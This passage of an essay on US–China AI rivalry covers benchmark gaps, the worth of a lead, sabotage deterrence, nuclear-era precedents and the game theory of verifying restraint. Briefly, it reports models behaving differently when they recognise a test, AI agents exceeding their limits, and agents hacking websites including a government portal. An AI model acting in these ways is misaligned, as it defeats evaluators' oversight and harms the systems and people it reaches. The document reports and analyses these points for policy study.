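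Most private investment in AI would probably have happened without rivalry between states, because companies expect to profit from selling AI and fear losing to each other. But governments can make investment easier by speeding up permits or dropping rules, and American officials have cited competition with China to justify both. Nobody has measured how much investment this has added.

Government restrictions on chips have sometimes made AI development slower than it would be if the market were left alone. Washington stops Nvidia from selling its best chips to willing buyers. Beijing keeps its own companies from collecting chips they want, which leaves 600,000 H200s unused in a warehouse. If China cared only about building the most capable model as soon as possible, it would let those chips in. It seems willing to develop AI more slowly now so that it depends less on the United States later.

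### The case against calling it a race

Sceptics of the race first question China's aims. The Cipher Brief argues that China rarely competes to have the best model and prefers one that is good enough, cheap and quick to spread. It describes China's AI industry as many companies with different ways of making money. Zhipu AI gets over 60 percent of its revenue from helping businesses use AI, and MiniMax gets about 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba gives its Qwen models away to attract customers to its cloud service. None of these companies needs the Chinese state to defeat the United States to profit.

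On this view, American policymakers mistake a commercial contest for a military one. Faster research and tighter chip controls would do little to help the United States compete for customers in countries where China's cheaper models are spreading. They might even hurt if they encourage buyers to look for a supplier whose government is less likely to cut them off.

The sceptics' other argument concerns who told Americans they were in a race. Transformer traces the story through a decade of lobbying. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a scandal over Facebook's use of personal data, he warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind China. In 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

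The idea of a race with China was good for business. Samm Sacks of the research organisation New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Palantir, whose chief executive said that either America or its adversaries would "own AI", won military contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, soon started an investment fund that buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies.

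Transformer's article discloses that the publication's main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped the chip controls. The article says that some people sincerely believe in the race, and it does not claim that companies invented the rivalry from nothing.

Companies have also used the rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia's Huang said that selling chips to China would weaken its chipmakers, while Anthropic's Amodei called for tighter controls so that China could not build powerful AI first. Each position suited the company that took it, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them. These interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't show which claims are false. For example, H. H. Mulliner wanted orders for naval guns in 1909, but he was right that Krupp was expanding.

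### Why the concern is still reasonable

The commercial motives of Chinese companies don't rule out military use. China's 2017 plan called for AI in military command, war-gaming and weapons. Peter Quaranto criticises the idea of an AI arms race in his article for the Kroc Institute, but he reports that both countries are expanding their fleets of unmanned vehicles. He mentions China's four-legged "robot wolves", which can fire weapons and were shown at an exercise, and an American start-up that hopes to build 50,000 humanoid robots by 2027 for battlefield tasks. He adds that the largest militaries want AI to play a greater part in command, possibly including some systems for managing nuclear weapons.

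Some Chinese companies have ambitious aims. DeepSeek says it wants to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the eventual goal. The Chinese government has not adopted these goals as national targets. But American laboratories had similar ambitions before their government took much interest, so foreign observers can't assume that Beijing will stay out.

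China's skill at spreading AI quickly is the sceptics' best evidence against a race, but it can also support the case that there is one. The Cipher Brief suggests that the decisive military advantage may go to whichever country deploys AI fastest across its forces, and that American certification of vendors and models can take over a year. If so, China's speed should worry American generals even if no Chinese company ever builds the best model.

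China also has reasons for concern. American officials have said that they want to hold back its chip industry, and the US Navy says its "AI-first" strategy will help it "out-learn and out-fight any adversary". A Chinese planner who took these statements at face value would prepare for the worst, even if he thought the Americans were only trying to protect themselves.

A reasonable concern about military AI can justify keeping certain chips from a rival's army, but it is a much weaker reason to reject safety rules for commercial models, particularly if those models could harm Americans too.

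### How the tests come out

The United States clearly names China as a reason for its policy, in both its plans and its speeches. China names the United States mainly as an obstacle. Chinese officials object to American controls and suspect that calls for a slowdown would keep China behind, but China's AI plans emphasize industry and adoption more than beating one country. The United States therefore fits the first test better than China does.

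Both countries pass the second test in chips. Washington has repeatedly closed the routes that Chinese buyers found around its export controls, and Beijing's mineral ban came a day after an American rule. Domestic politics explains some of the American moves, and China wanted its own chips before the controls existed, but neither country's policy would look the same without the other's. There is much less evidence of this kind of response in civilian adoption. China would have good reason to put AI in its factories even if the United States had no AI industry.

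The third test gives the most mixed result. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon calls for speed to stay ahead of adversaries, and armies are not ordinary customers, so US military AI probably passes. Secrecy makes China's military AI harder to judge. In commercial AI, most of the speed comes from competition between companies, and the governments' contribution is unknown. China is developing its own chips faster than its companies would have chosen to, but it is also keeping better chips from them.

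The two countries are therefore racing in chips, and probably in military AI. In the wider economy they are rivals, but not clearly in a race as defined here. For superintelligence, the evidence of a race between states comes mostly from the American side. That would change if Beijing let the stored H200s through in large numbers and gave them to a few laboratories for training, because it would be prioritizing speed over independence.

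## How long does a lead last, and can it benefit the rest of the world?

A lead is worth more if it lasts. If the United States built superintelligence five years before China, it would have time to use its advantage, for good or ill, but with a lead of five weeks it might not. By most measures taken in 2026, the best Chinese models are four to ten months behind the best American ones.

### Measuring the gap

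Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score. A model's lag is the time since a rival first reached the same score. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April, so DeepSeek was seven or eight months behind. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

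Any one model's lag can only be estimated roughly. Epoch's score for DeepSeek-V3.2 ranges from 141.0 to 147.2 within its margin of error. American models had reached the lower score about a year earlier and the higher one about five months earlier.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but this isn't quite a comparison between countries, because OpenAI has released an open model and Alibaba has kept its Qwen3-Max closed.

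Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. Open-weight models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model nearly seven months older.

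Stanford University's AI Index reached a very different conclusion, that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed". In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The index uses Arena scores, as Rogelberg (2026) reported, which come from people choosing the better of two answers. If one model leads another by $d$ points, people should prefer its answer with probability

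$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The top scores are around 1,500, so a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, which means people would prefer the American model's answer 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any model.

Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a gap that Bloomberg Intelligence found in October, and this figure has a similar problem. DeepSeek scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of tests, and Anthropic scored 83.4. If those scores are percentages of the available marks, DeepSeek lost about 14 percent more marks than Anthropic did.

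### Why the figures disagree

Chinese models tend to do better on tests whose questions are public. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, who found them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be unintentionally training their models to do well on the public tests. But GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, beat ChatGPT 5.5 on a new office-work exam that it could not have trained for.

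The size of the measured lead depends at least as much on the choice of task. According to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 81 on a test of computer commands, where Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 85, but on long programming tasks it scored 13 and Opus 4.8 scored 26. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the leading American models at building web interfaces in July. Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model far behind the newest American ones at cyberattacks.

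Developers also choose which results to publicise. Zhipu said its GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's wider set of cyber tests and estimated that GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best closed models.

It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and said China was losing ground. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months. AISI and Bloomberg Intelligence,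 however, found that the gap was narrowing.

Old benchmarks can make the gap between two models seem to close when it hasn't. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once both models can answer nearly all the questions, they get similar scores even if one could handle much harder problems.

| Measure | Models compared | Gap |
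|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | Chinese and American, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| General index (Epoch AI) | Open and closed, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber tests (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models | 4–7 months |
| Cyber tests (Barry) | GLM-5.3 against closed models | 6–7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields (The Decoder) | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models | 8 months |
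| Stanford's AI Index (Business Today) | Best of each country, March 2026 | 2.7% |

The United States ranks 24th in the world in the share of people who use generative AI, which none of the figures above measures. Its share is 28.3 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore and 54 percent in the United Arab Emirates, as The Next Web (2026) reported from the same Stanford index. A country can therefore gain a great deal from AI without building the best model.

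### How a lead shrinks

When a company publishes a method, its rivals can use it too. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, including the Chinese ones. Companies now publish less, but their products can still show rivals what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, but hid most of the reasoning. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and published its own method.

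Open models help rivals even more, because rivals can start with a finished one. American companies benefit too. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its coding model on a Chinese open model.

A rival can also copy a closed model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Exame reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of organising such an operation, and that Moonshot had not responded publicly by late July. The two companies compete, so the accusation needs independent evidence.

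A model distilled only from another model's answers is unlikely to go far beyond that model, and it learns little about questions the other model refuses to answer. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at cyberattacks.

Chinese companies can also catch up through skill. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* gives this as the simplest explanation for Zhipu's progress, because the company has been developing its line of models since 2021. Epoch AI explains that laboratories with fewer chips can partly compensate by using them more efficiently. Overtaking is harder. Epoch AI also identifies the cost of making chips in China and the poor software for them as major obstacles.

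Theft could end a lead suddenly, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, though they would still need chips to run it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese firms.

Employees can legally take knowledge with them when they leave. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, and made him its chief AI scientist in 2025. Governments can make such losses worse by treating foreign scientists as spies. The United States held the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen under suspicion for five years, then let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme.

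A government can slow some of these leaks with better security. But secrecy also keeps useful safety research from other laboratories, and researchers who can't discuss their work may make slower progress.

### The case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that if somebody is going to lead in AI, it matters who. He thought AI might match human researchers by 2027 and then do their work so fast that ten years of progress would take a year or less. In his view, the first country to reach that point would have a decisive military advantage. He compared it to the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with newer weapons destroyed much of Iraq's army and lost few of its own soldiers.

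Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to lead because he expected potential attackers to be deterred once they saw that they could not win. This assumes that attackers can judge the leader's strength and expect the lead to last. If the lead seems likely to disappear, they can wait, and the leader may be tempted to act while it is still ahead.

He also feared what an authoritarian winner would do. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and failed, partly because some troops refused to storm the parliament building. AI-controlled weapons might carry out such an order. A dictatorship that no longer needed willing soldiers could last a very long time, and one that led the world in AI might impose its system on other countries.

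This is a powerful argument, and someone who cares equally about everyone in the world could accept it. But it assumes that a democratic winner would stay democratic. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the danger of a coup, the country would need legal and technical limits on its leaders before it won.

Finally, a lead could give the leader time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a year or two would leave some margin to get safety right, while a month or two would force a rush. This assumes that the leader would use the time for safety, and that its rival wouldn't become more reckless while trying to catch up.

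Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) puts more weight on slowing down. It calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. The argument assumes that AI is beginning to improve itself, that companies can agree to slow down, and that the democracies lead by enough to slow down without an autocracy passing them.

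A lead used for extra testing soon runs out. Suppose a country is seven months ahead and delays each new generation of models by two months to run more tests. If its rival keeps going at full speed, the fourth delay puts the rival in front. To slow down permanently without falling behind, the country therefore needs its rival to slow down too.

### Could one state dominate for good?

For AI to give one state lasting dominance, the state's lead would first have to become very large. It would then have to turn that lead into military power before anyone caught up, overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons, and stop other countries from ever building similar AI. If each step had a 50 percent chance given that the previous ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 41 percent.

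The first step is possible if AI greatly speeds up research. At ten times today's pace, a seven-month lead would represent nearly six years of today's progress. However, the rival would reach the same point seven months later unless the leader stopped it. The leader would have to build and test new weapons in those seven months, and better software wouldn't speed up some physical steps, such as waiting for concrete to set.

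Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle if Fearon is right that even AGI could not reliably destroy a rival's arsenal. Superintelligence might find a new way to do it, but we have no evidence that one exists. A leader that succeeded would still have to monitor every large data centre in the world.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning would allow complete domination. They argue that racing would raise the risk of nuclear conflict and leave less time for safety research, while cooperation could bring most of the benefits at a much lower risk. They conclude that racing is not in any country's interest.

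Their conclusion doesn't require dominance to be impossible. If it is merely unlikely, a government gains less from racing, while the risks remain.

### The threat of sabotage

A rival might also attack before the leader could dominate it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage any project that seems likely to give a rival sole control of superintelligence. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals could start by spying and secretly disrupting a model's training. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres.

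Wang's "AI War" advertisement had appeared less than two months earlier, but the strategy would let countries compete over chips, drones and economic growth while deterring a bid for superintelligence.

Suppose China thinks an American project has a 30 percent chance of giving the United States dominance, which China would count as a loss of 100. A cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project but would bring retaliation, which China would count as a loss of 10. The attack prevents an expected loss of 15, so China attacks. If China puts the chance of dominance at 15 percent, the attack prevents an expected loss of only 7.5, so China waits. An American company's exaggerated claims could therefore be enough to provoke an attack.

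Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with their critics that an all-out attempt at dominance would be dangerous, but disagree with them about how best to prevent it. Their strategy relies mainly on the threat of sabotage, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation but accept that carefully designed deterrence might help.

A rival would struggle to know when to sabotage an AI project, because no event as recognisable as a nuclear explosion marks the moment when ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. It may attack because of a false alarm or wait until it is too late. Destroying one data centre may also achieve little if copies of the model survive elsewhere, and it could cut off customers in countries with no part in the dispute.

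The strategy recommends making clear which projects would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This is in tension with Frelinger and Mueller's advice to make the American AI industry more resilient, because data centres that can survive sabotage, though safer for their owners, are more alarming to a rival that relies on being able to disable them.

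The threat might still discourage a government from racing for dominance. But the threat depends on each side judging the other's progress accurately, and the United States could not even count Soviet missiles correctly in the late 1950s.

### The four-year nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, a decisive new weapon, from July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build one. In July 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

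Publication and theft both shortened the monopoly. In August 1945 the American government published a report that described in general terms how it had made the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave Soviet agents the design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American one. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so without it the monopoly would probably have lasted five or six years instead of four.

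The monopoly also gave the United States only limited control over the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. But Stalin did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied Berlin, so American power may have limited what he was willing to risk.

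Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons. President Truman did not make this threat, which supports the claim that a democratic leader might use a large lead with restraint. But this is only one case, and a different president might have decided otherwise.

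In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. China has a similar objection to a slowdown that preserves the American lead.

AI could give its owner more power than fifty atomic bombs did, because the owner could run as many copies as its chips allowed. AI could also spread faster than the bomb. The Soviet Union had the bomb's design by 1945 and still needed four years to make the plutonium and build the weapon, but a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost immediately.

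### Would the winner share?

The nuclear monopoly also shows that a leading state may stop sharing technology even with an ally that helped develop it. British scientists had helped build the bomb under a wartime agreement, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

The United States was more generous with money. From 1948 the Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion to recover from the war. The plan also served American interests, because a richer Europe was less likely to turn communist and could buy more American goods. Satellite navigation is another hopeful case, since anyone with a receiver can use the American system for free, although the military made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000.

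Countries share less readily when supplies are short. In January 2021, the head of the World Health Organization said that at least 49 richer countries had administered more than 39 million doses of Covid vaccine, while one of the poorest had administered 25. Supply is only partly a constraint for AI, because copying a model costs almost nothing but every answer uses chips and electricity that somebody else may want.

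Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, even with China, once it was clear that America would win. Such a promise, like an AI company's promise to donate its profits, would be hard to enforce after a victory. Other countries could more easily enforce a promise made earlier, while they could still withhold chips, equipment or money.

### Countries outside the rivalry

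In June 2026, foreign users discovered how easily a country that leads in AI could withdraw access. Hindustan Times reports that on the 12th the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, Anthropic's latest model, and that Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. A bank in Brazil or a hospital in Kenya could have lost the model without doing anything wrong.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, promised "radical openness" and criticised AI that was "subject to revocation at any moment". Zhipu had a commercial reason to say so, but neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that somebody has already downloaded. Zhipu can still keep its next model closed.

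Running an open model still costs money. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill most of the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Such a server cost around $300,000 even before prices tripled in China. A ministry or a large company can afford that, but a village clinic would have to pay someone else to run the model.

Chinese models do not always save money. On one software engineering test, GLM-5.2 cost more than its American competitors because it used more text to reach an answer. But AISI found it cheaper on cyber tasks, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Calcalist reports that worries about data security also discourage some customers, especially banks. Customers who run the model on their own computers avoid some of that risk, but not the risk of hidden flaws in the model.

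Open models can also harm the countries they help. AISI warns that anyone can remove the models' safeguards and that nobody can recall the models once they are released. A poorer country with old software and few security engineers may suffer most if criminals use these models.

A lead in closed models can benefit the whole world. If open models are four to seven months behind, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. But this works only for defenders with access to those models. The American government banned foreigners from Fable 5, which stopped them from using it to prepare.

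Middle powers, such as Britain, India and Brazil, can reduce their dependence by using both American and Chinese models, which gives each supplier a reason to offer good terms. Using both may become harder. According to Semafor, Reuters reported in August that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side and stay out of Beijing's AI framework. A country that had to choose would lose much of its bargaining power, and poorer countries have less to begin with.

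### When would a lead help everyone?

Suppose the outcome is worth 100 to the world if country A wins safely, 40 if country B does, and 0 if there is a disaster. At a normal pace, the risk of disaster is 5 percent, and A has a 60 percent chance of winning if there is no disaster. Racing raises the risk to 15 percent and A's chance of winning to 80 percent. The expected value for the world rises from 72.2 to 74.8, so the world benefits on average when A races.

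If B's victory were worth 60 instead of 40, racing would lower the score from 79.8 to 78.2. Racing lowers the score once B's victory is worth more than about 52, so whether it helps can depend entirely on a person's opinion of China or the United States.

The calculation also assumes that B doesn't respond. If B races too and brings A's chance of winning back to 60 percent, the risk remains 15 percent. With B's victory worth 40, the score falls to 64.6, lower than if neither had raced. So even a country that is right that its rival's victory would be worse for the world can do harm by trying to get ahead.

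A national lead is most likely to raise global welfare under these conditions.

| Condition | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| The lead is long enough to use | Partly. It is several months on most measures and very small on some |
| The leader spends it on safety | A little. The known pauses lasted weeks and followed incidents |
| The rival does not respond with recklessness or sabotage | Unclear for superintelligence. In chips, China has responded with self-reliance |
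| The leader controls its AI, and the law controls the leader | Not reliably. AI agents have already exceeded their limits, and nobody has tested the law against superintelligence |
| Other countries share in the benefits | Partly. Many use American AI, but Washington can cut them off |

The last condition would be the easiest for the United States to improve by itself. It could guarantee foreign hospitals and network defenders access to American models, with a notice period before any suspension. This would barely reduce its lead over China, and it would give other countries a reason to want that lead to continue.

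## How can rivals restrain themselves without falling behind?

A country that slows down alone eventually loses its lead, so it needs a reason to expect that its rival will slow down too. If two countries play a prisoner's dilemma only once, neither has such a reason. But governments deal with each other for decades, and one that cheats on an agreement this year may suffer for it every year afterward.

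### Why cheating has to come to light quickly

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country scores 3 if both hold back, 5 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Suppose the two countries play it every year, and each holds back until it catches the other racing, then races for good. A country that cheats scores 5 a year until its rival finds out, and 1 a year afterwards.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much the country cares about later years, which the discount factor $\delta$ measures. If $\delta$ is 0.8, a point next year is worth 0.8 today, and a point the year after is worth 0.64. If the rival takes $k$ years to discover the cheating, holding back is at least as good as cheating when

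$$\delta^k \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

The numerator is what a cheating state gains each year before its rival catches it, and the denominator is how far its score falls afterwards. With $\delta$ at 0.8, holding back permanently has a present value of 15 points.

| Years before detection ($k$) | $\delta^k$ | Value of cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.0 | Hold back |
| 2 | 0.64 | 12.2 | Hold back |
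| 3 | 0.512 | 14.8 | Hold back |
| 4 | 0.410 | 16.8 | Cheat |

One more year of delay in detection is enough to end the agreement, even if neither country has become more hostile. More patient governments can tolerate slower detection. Restraint survives a six-year delay at a discount factor of $\delta=0.9$, but only a one-year delay at $\delta=0.5$.

The discount factor must also reflect the chance that the contest ends. If that chance is 20 percent a year, $\delta$ is 0.8 even for a perfectly patient government. AI could make the chance much higher. If a state that cheated had an 80 percent chance of ending the contest within a year, $\delta$ would be 0.2 and its rival would have to catch it within about five months. The real deadline would be even shorter, because the formula excludes payoffs after the contest ends, and a state that won by cheating would continue to benefit.

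Restraint is harder to sustain when both countries can see a last round coming. Neither can punish cheating after that round, so both race in it. That leaves them no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Superintelligence might be such a last round, though it helps a little that nobody knows when it will arrive.

Punishing a cheat forever is also risky when inspectors make mistakes. If they have a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm each year, the agreement has only a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winning program, tit for tat, began by cooperating and then copied its opponent's last move, so it punished cheating but resumed cooperating once its opponent did. Two such programs can still keep retaliating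 against each other endlessly after one false alarm, which is a reason to investigate before responding in full.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because few companies can make the advanced ones and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. President Biden's revoked order required companies to report training runs to the government once they reached $10^{26}$ calculations. A run of that size would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, if the chips worked at 40 percent of their top speed. The chips would draw around 40 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines they need.

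A cluster of 750 such chips, the approximate threshold in the American export rule of November 2026, would need more than ten years for the same run. So inspectors could start with the big sites and ignore thousands of small ones. But if better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, after three years the small cluster could train an equally capable model in about five months. The countries would have to revise any limit on chips regularly and agree on each revision.

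Counting chips shows only what a country could do with them, so inspectors would also need to check how it uses them. They could ask each data centre to keep records of its work and hand over a digital fingerprint of every record, which reveals nothing about the contents but shows if anyone changes them later. The inspectors would then choose some records at random and repeat the calculations on computers that both countries trust, and a different result would mean that the record was false.

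Suppose a country falsifies 5 percent of its records to hide a forbidden training run. Inspectors who checked 60 records at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If the country falsified only 1 percent, they would need to check about 300 for the same confidence. These checks cover only chips inspectors know about, so they would still have to trace chips from the factory and look for hidden sites.

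*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that even states that distrust each other could eventually check compliance with many kinds of AI agreement without revealing their most sensitive secrets. Much of the equipment still needs research and testing, so a government that signed an agreement today would have to rely on weaker methods.

Testing the models themselves is useful but easier to cheat. A developer could hand over a weaker model than the one it uses, unless inspectors check that the two models' fingerprints match. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that fails to design a cyberattack in the laboratory may also succeed later with better tools.

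Some things are probably impossible for inspectors to verify. No search could prove that a country had deleted every copy of a model, or that its researchers hadn't thought of a more efficient way to train one. A model's purpose is also hard to check, because new instructions can turn a defensive model to offensive work.

Inspection also creates security risks. A visitor to a data centre might steal a model or learn which military units use it, and saboteurs could use a full list of data centres to choose targets. If these risks lowered each country's score by 1 point a year for as long as the agreement lasted, each would score 2 a year instead of 3, still more than the 1 it would get from a race. With $\delta$ at 0.8, restraint would then hold only if inspectors caught a cheat within one year. Intrusive inspection therefore has to detect cheating much faster than satellites and spies do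 to be worth having.

### What earlier agreements checked

Governments have tried to restrain dangerous technologies with very different amounts of checking.

| Agreement | Main terms | What states checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan, with less for France and Italy | No inspections, but battleships are hard to hide | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936 |
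| Baruch Plan, 1946 | An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would then give up its bombs | Nothing, because the plan never took effect | The Soviet Union refused |
| SALT I, 1972 | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Launchers, by satellite | It expired in 1977, and later treaties set new limits |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Two defensive missile sites each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | Sites and radars, by satellite | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
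| START I (1991) and New START (2010) | Limits on long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Missiles and warheads, through visits, shared data and satellites | START I expired in 2009 and New START in February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A complete ban on developing, making or storing biological weapons | Nothing routinely | Still in force, after a huge Soviet violation |

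The Washington treaty gives some hope that a country in second place will accept a limit. Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had. In return, both countries promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan safer in its own waters. American negotiators also knew how far they could push Japan, because their codebreakers were reading its telegrams.

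The Washington Naval Treaty stopped a battleship race, but navies then competed in building cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. A limit on training runs could likewise lead states to spend more on drones or on running existing models on more chips. Many Japanese officers also resented that the treaty allowed Japan fewer battleships than Britain or the United States, which helped end the treaty.

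The Baruch Plan failed partly because of the order of its steps. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. The plan also removed the veto over punishment for violators, and Moscow expected to lose most votes at the United Nations. Even if the United States had destroyed its bombs first, its scientists would still have known how to build more. A country that pauses AI development likewise keeps its knowledge, so the country behind may feel that only the leader can safely stop.

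The missile treaties worked better when they limited things that satellites could count. SALT I froze launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The radar had been under construction for several years but was not yet working, so the Soviet Union had gained nothing. It admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

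This case shows that $k$ in the formula should measure how long one side benefits from cheating before the other responds. Cheating that takes years to prepare may be discovered before it brings any benefit. That would apply to a secret data centre but perhaps not to a stolen model.

New START allowed the United States and Russia to conduct up to 18 inspections a year. They stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. President Trump wants a replacement that includes China. As Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* explains, Beijing has little incentive to accept limits when it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China also trails the United States in AI, but by much less.

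The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent, because weapons laboratories look like medical ones, much as military data centres look like civilian ones. After signing it, the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme behind a network of civilian drug and vaccine institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed bad meat. Firm evidence of the whole programme came only in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain. With $\delta$ at 0.8, a 14-year delay gives $\delta^{14}$ of 0.04, far below the 0.5 that restraint requires.

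The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 and kept to the ban without inspectors, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. A state can keep an unverified promise when it doesn't much want what it is giving up, but few governments feel that way about AI.

### Five ways to hold back

The least demanding option is for a country to choose defensive uses of AI without asking for anything in return. It then loses less if it wrongly trusts a rival. In the trust game described earlier, a country that holds back alone scores 0, so it should hold back only if it is more than 33 percent confident that its rival will do the same. If well-defended networks and spare data centres raised that score to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 20 percent. The main objection is that an ambitious rival may carry on anyway, as the Soviet Union did when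 it expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had abandoned its own.

Incident warnings are meant to stop a government from retaliating over an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche said in November 2026 that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. By then, OpenAI's agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal.

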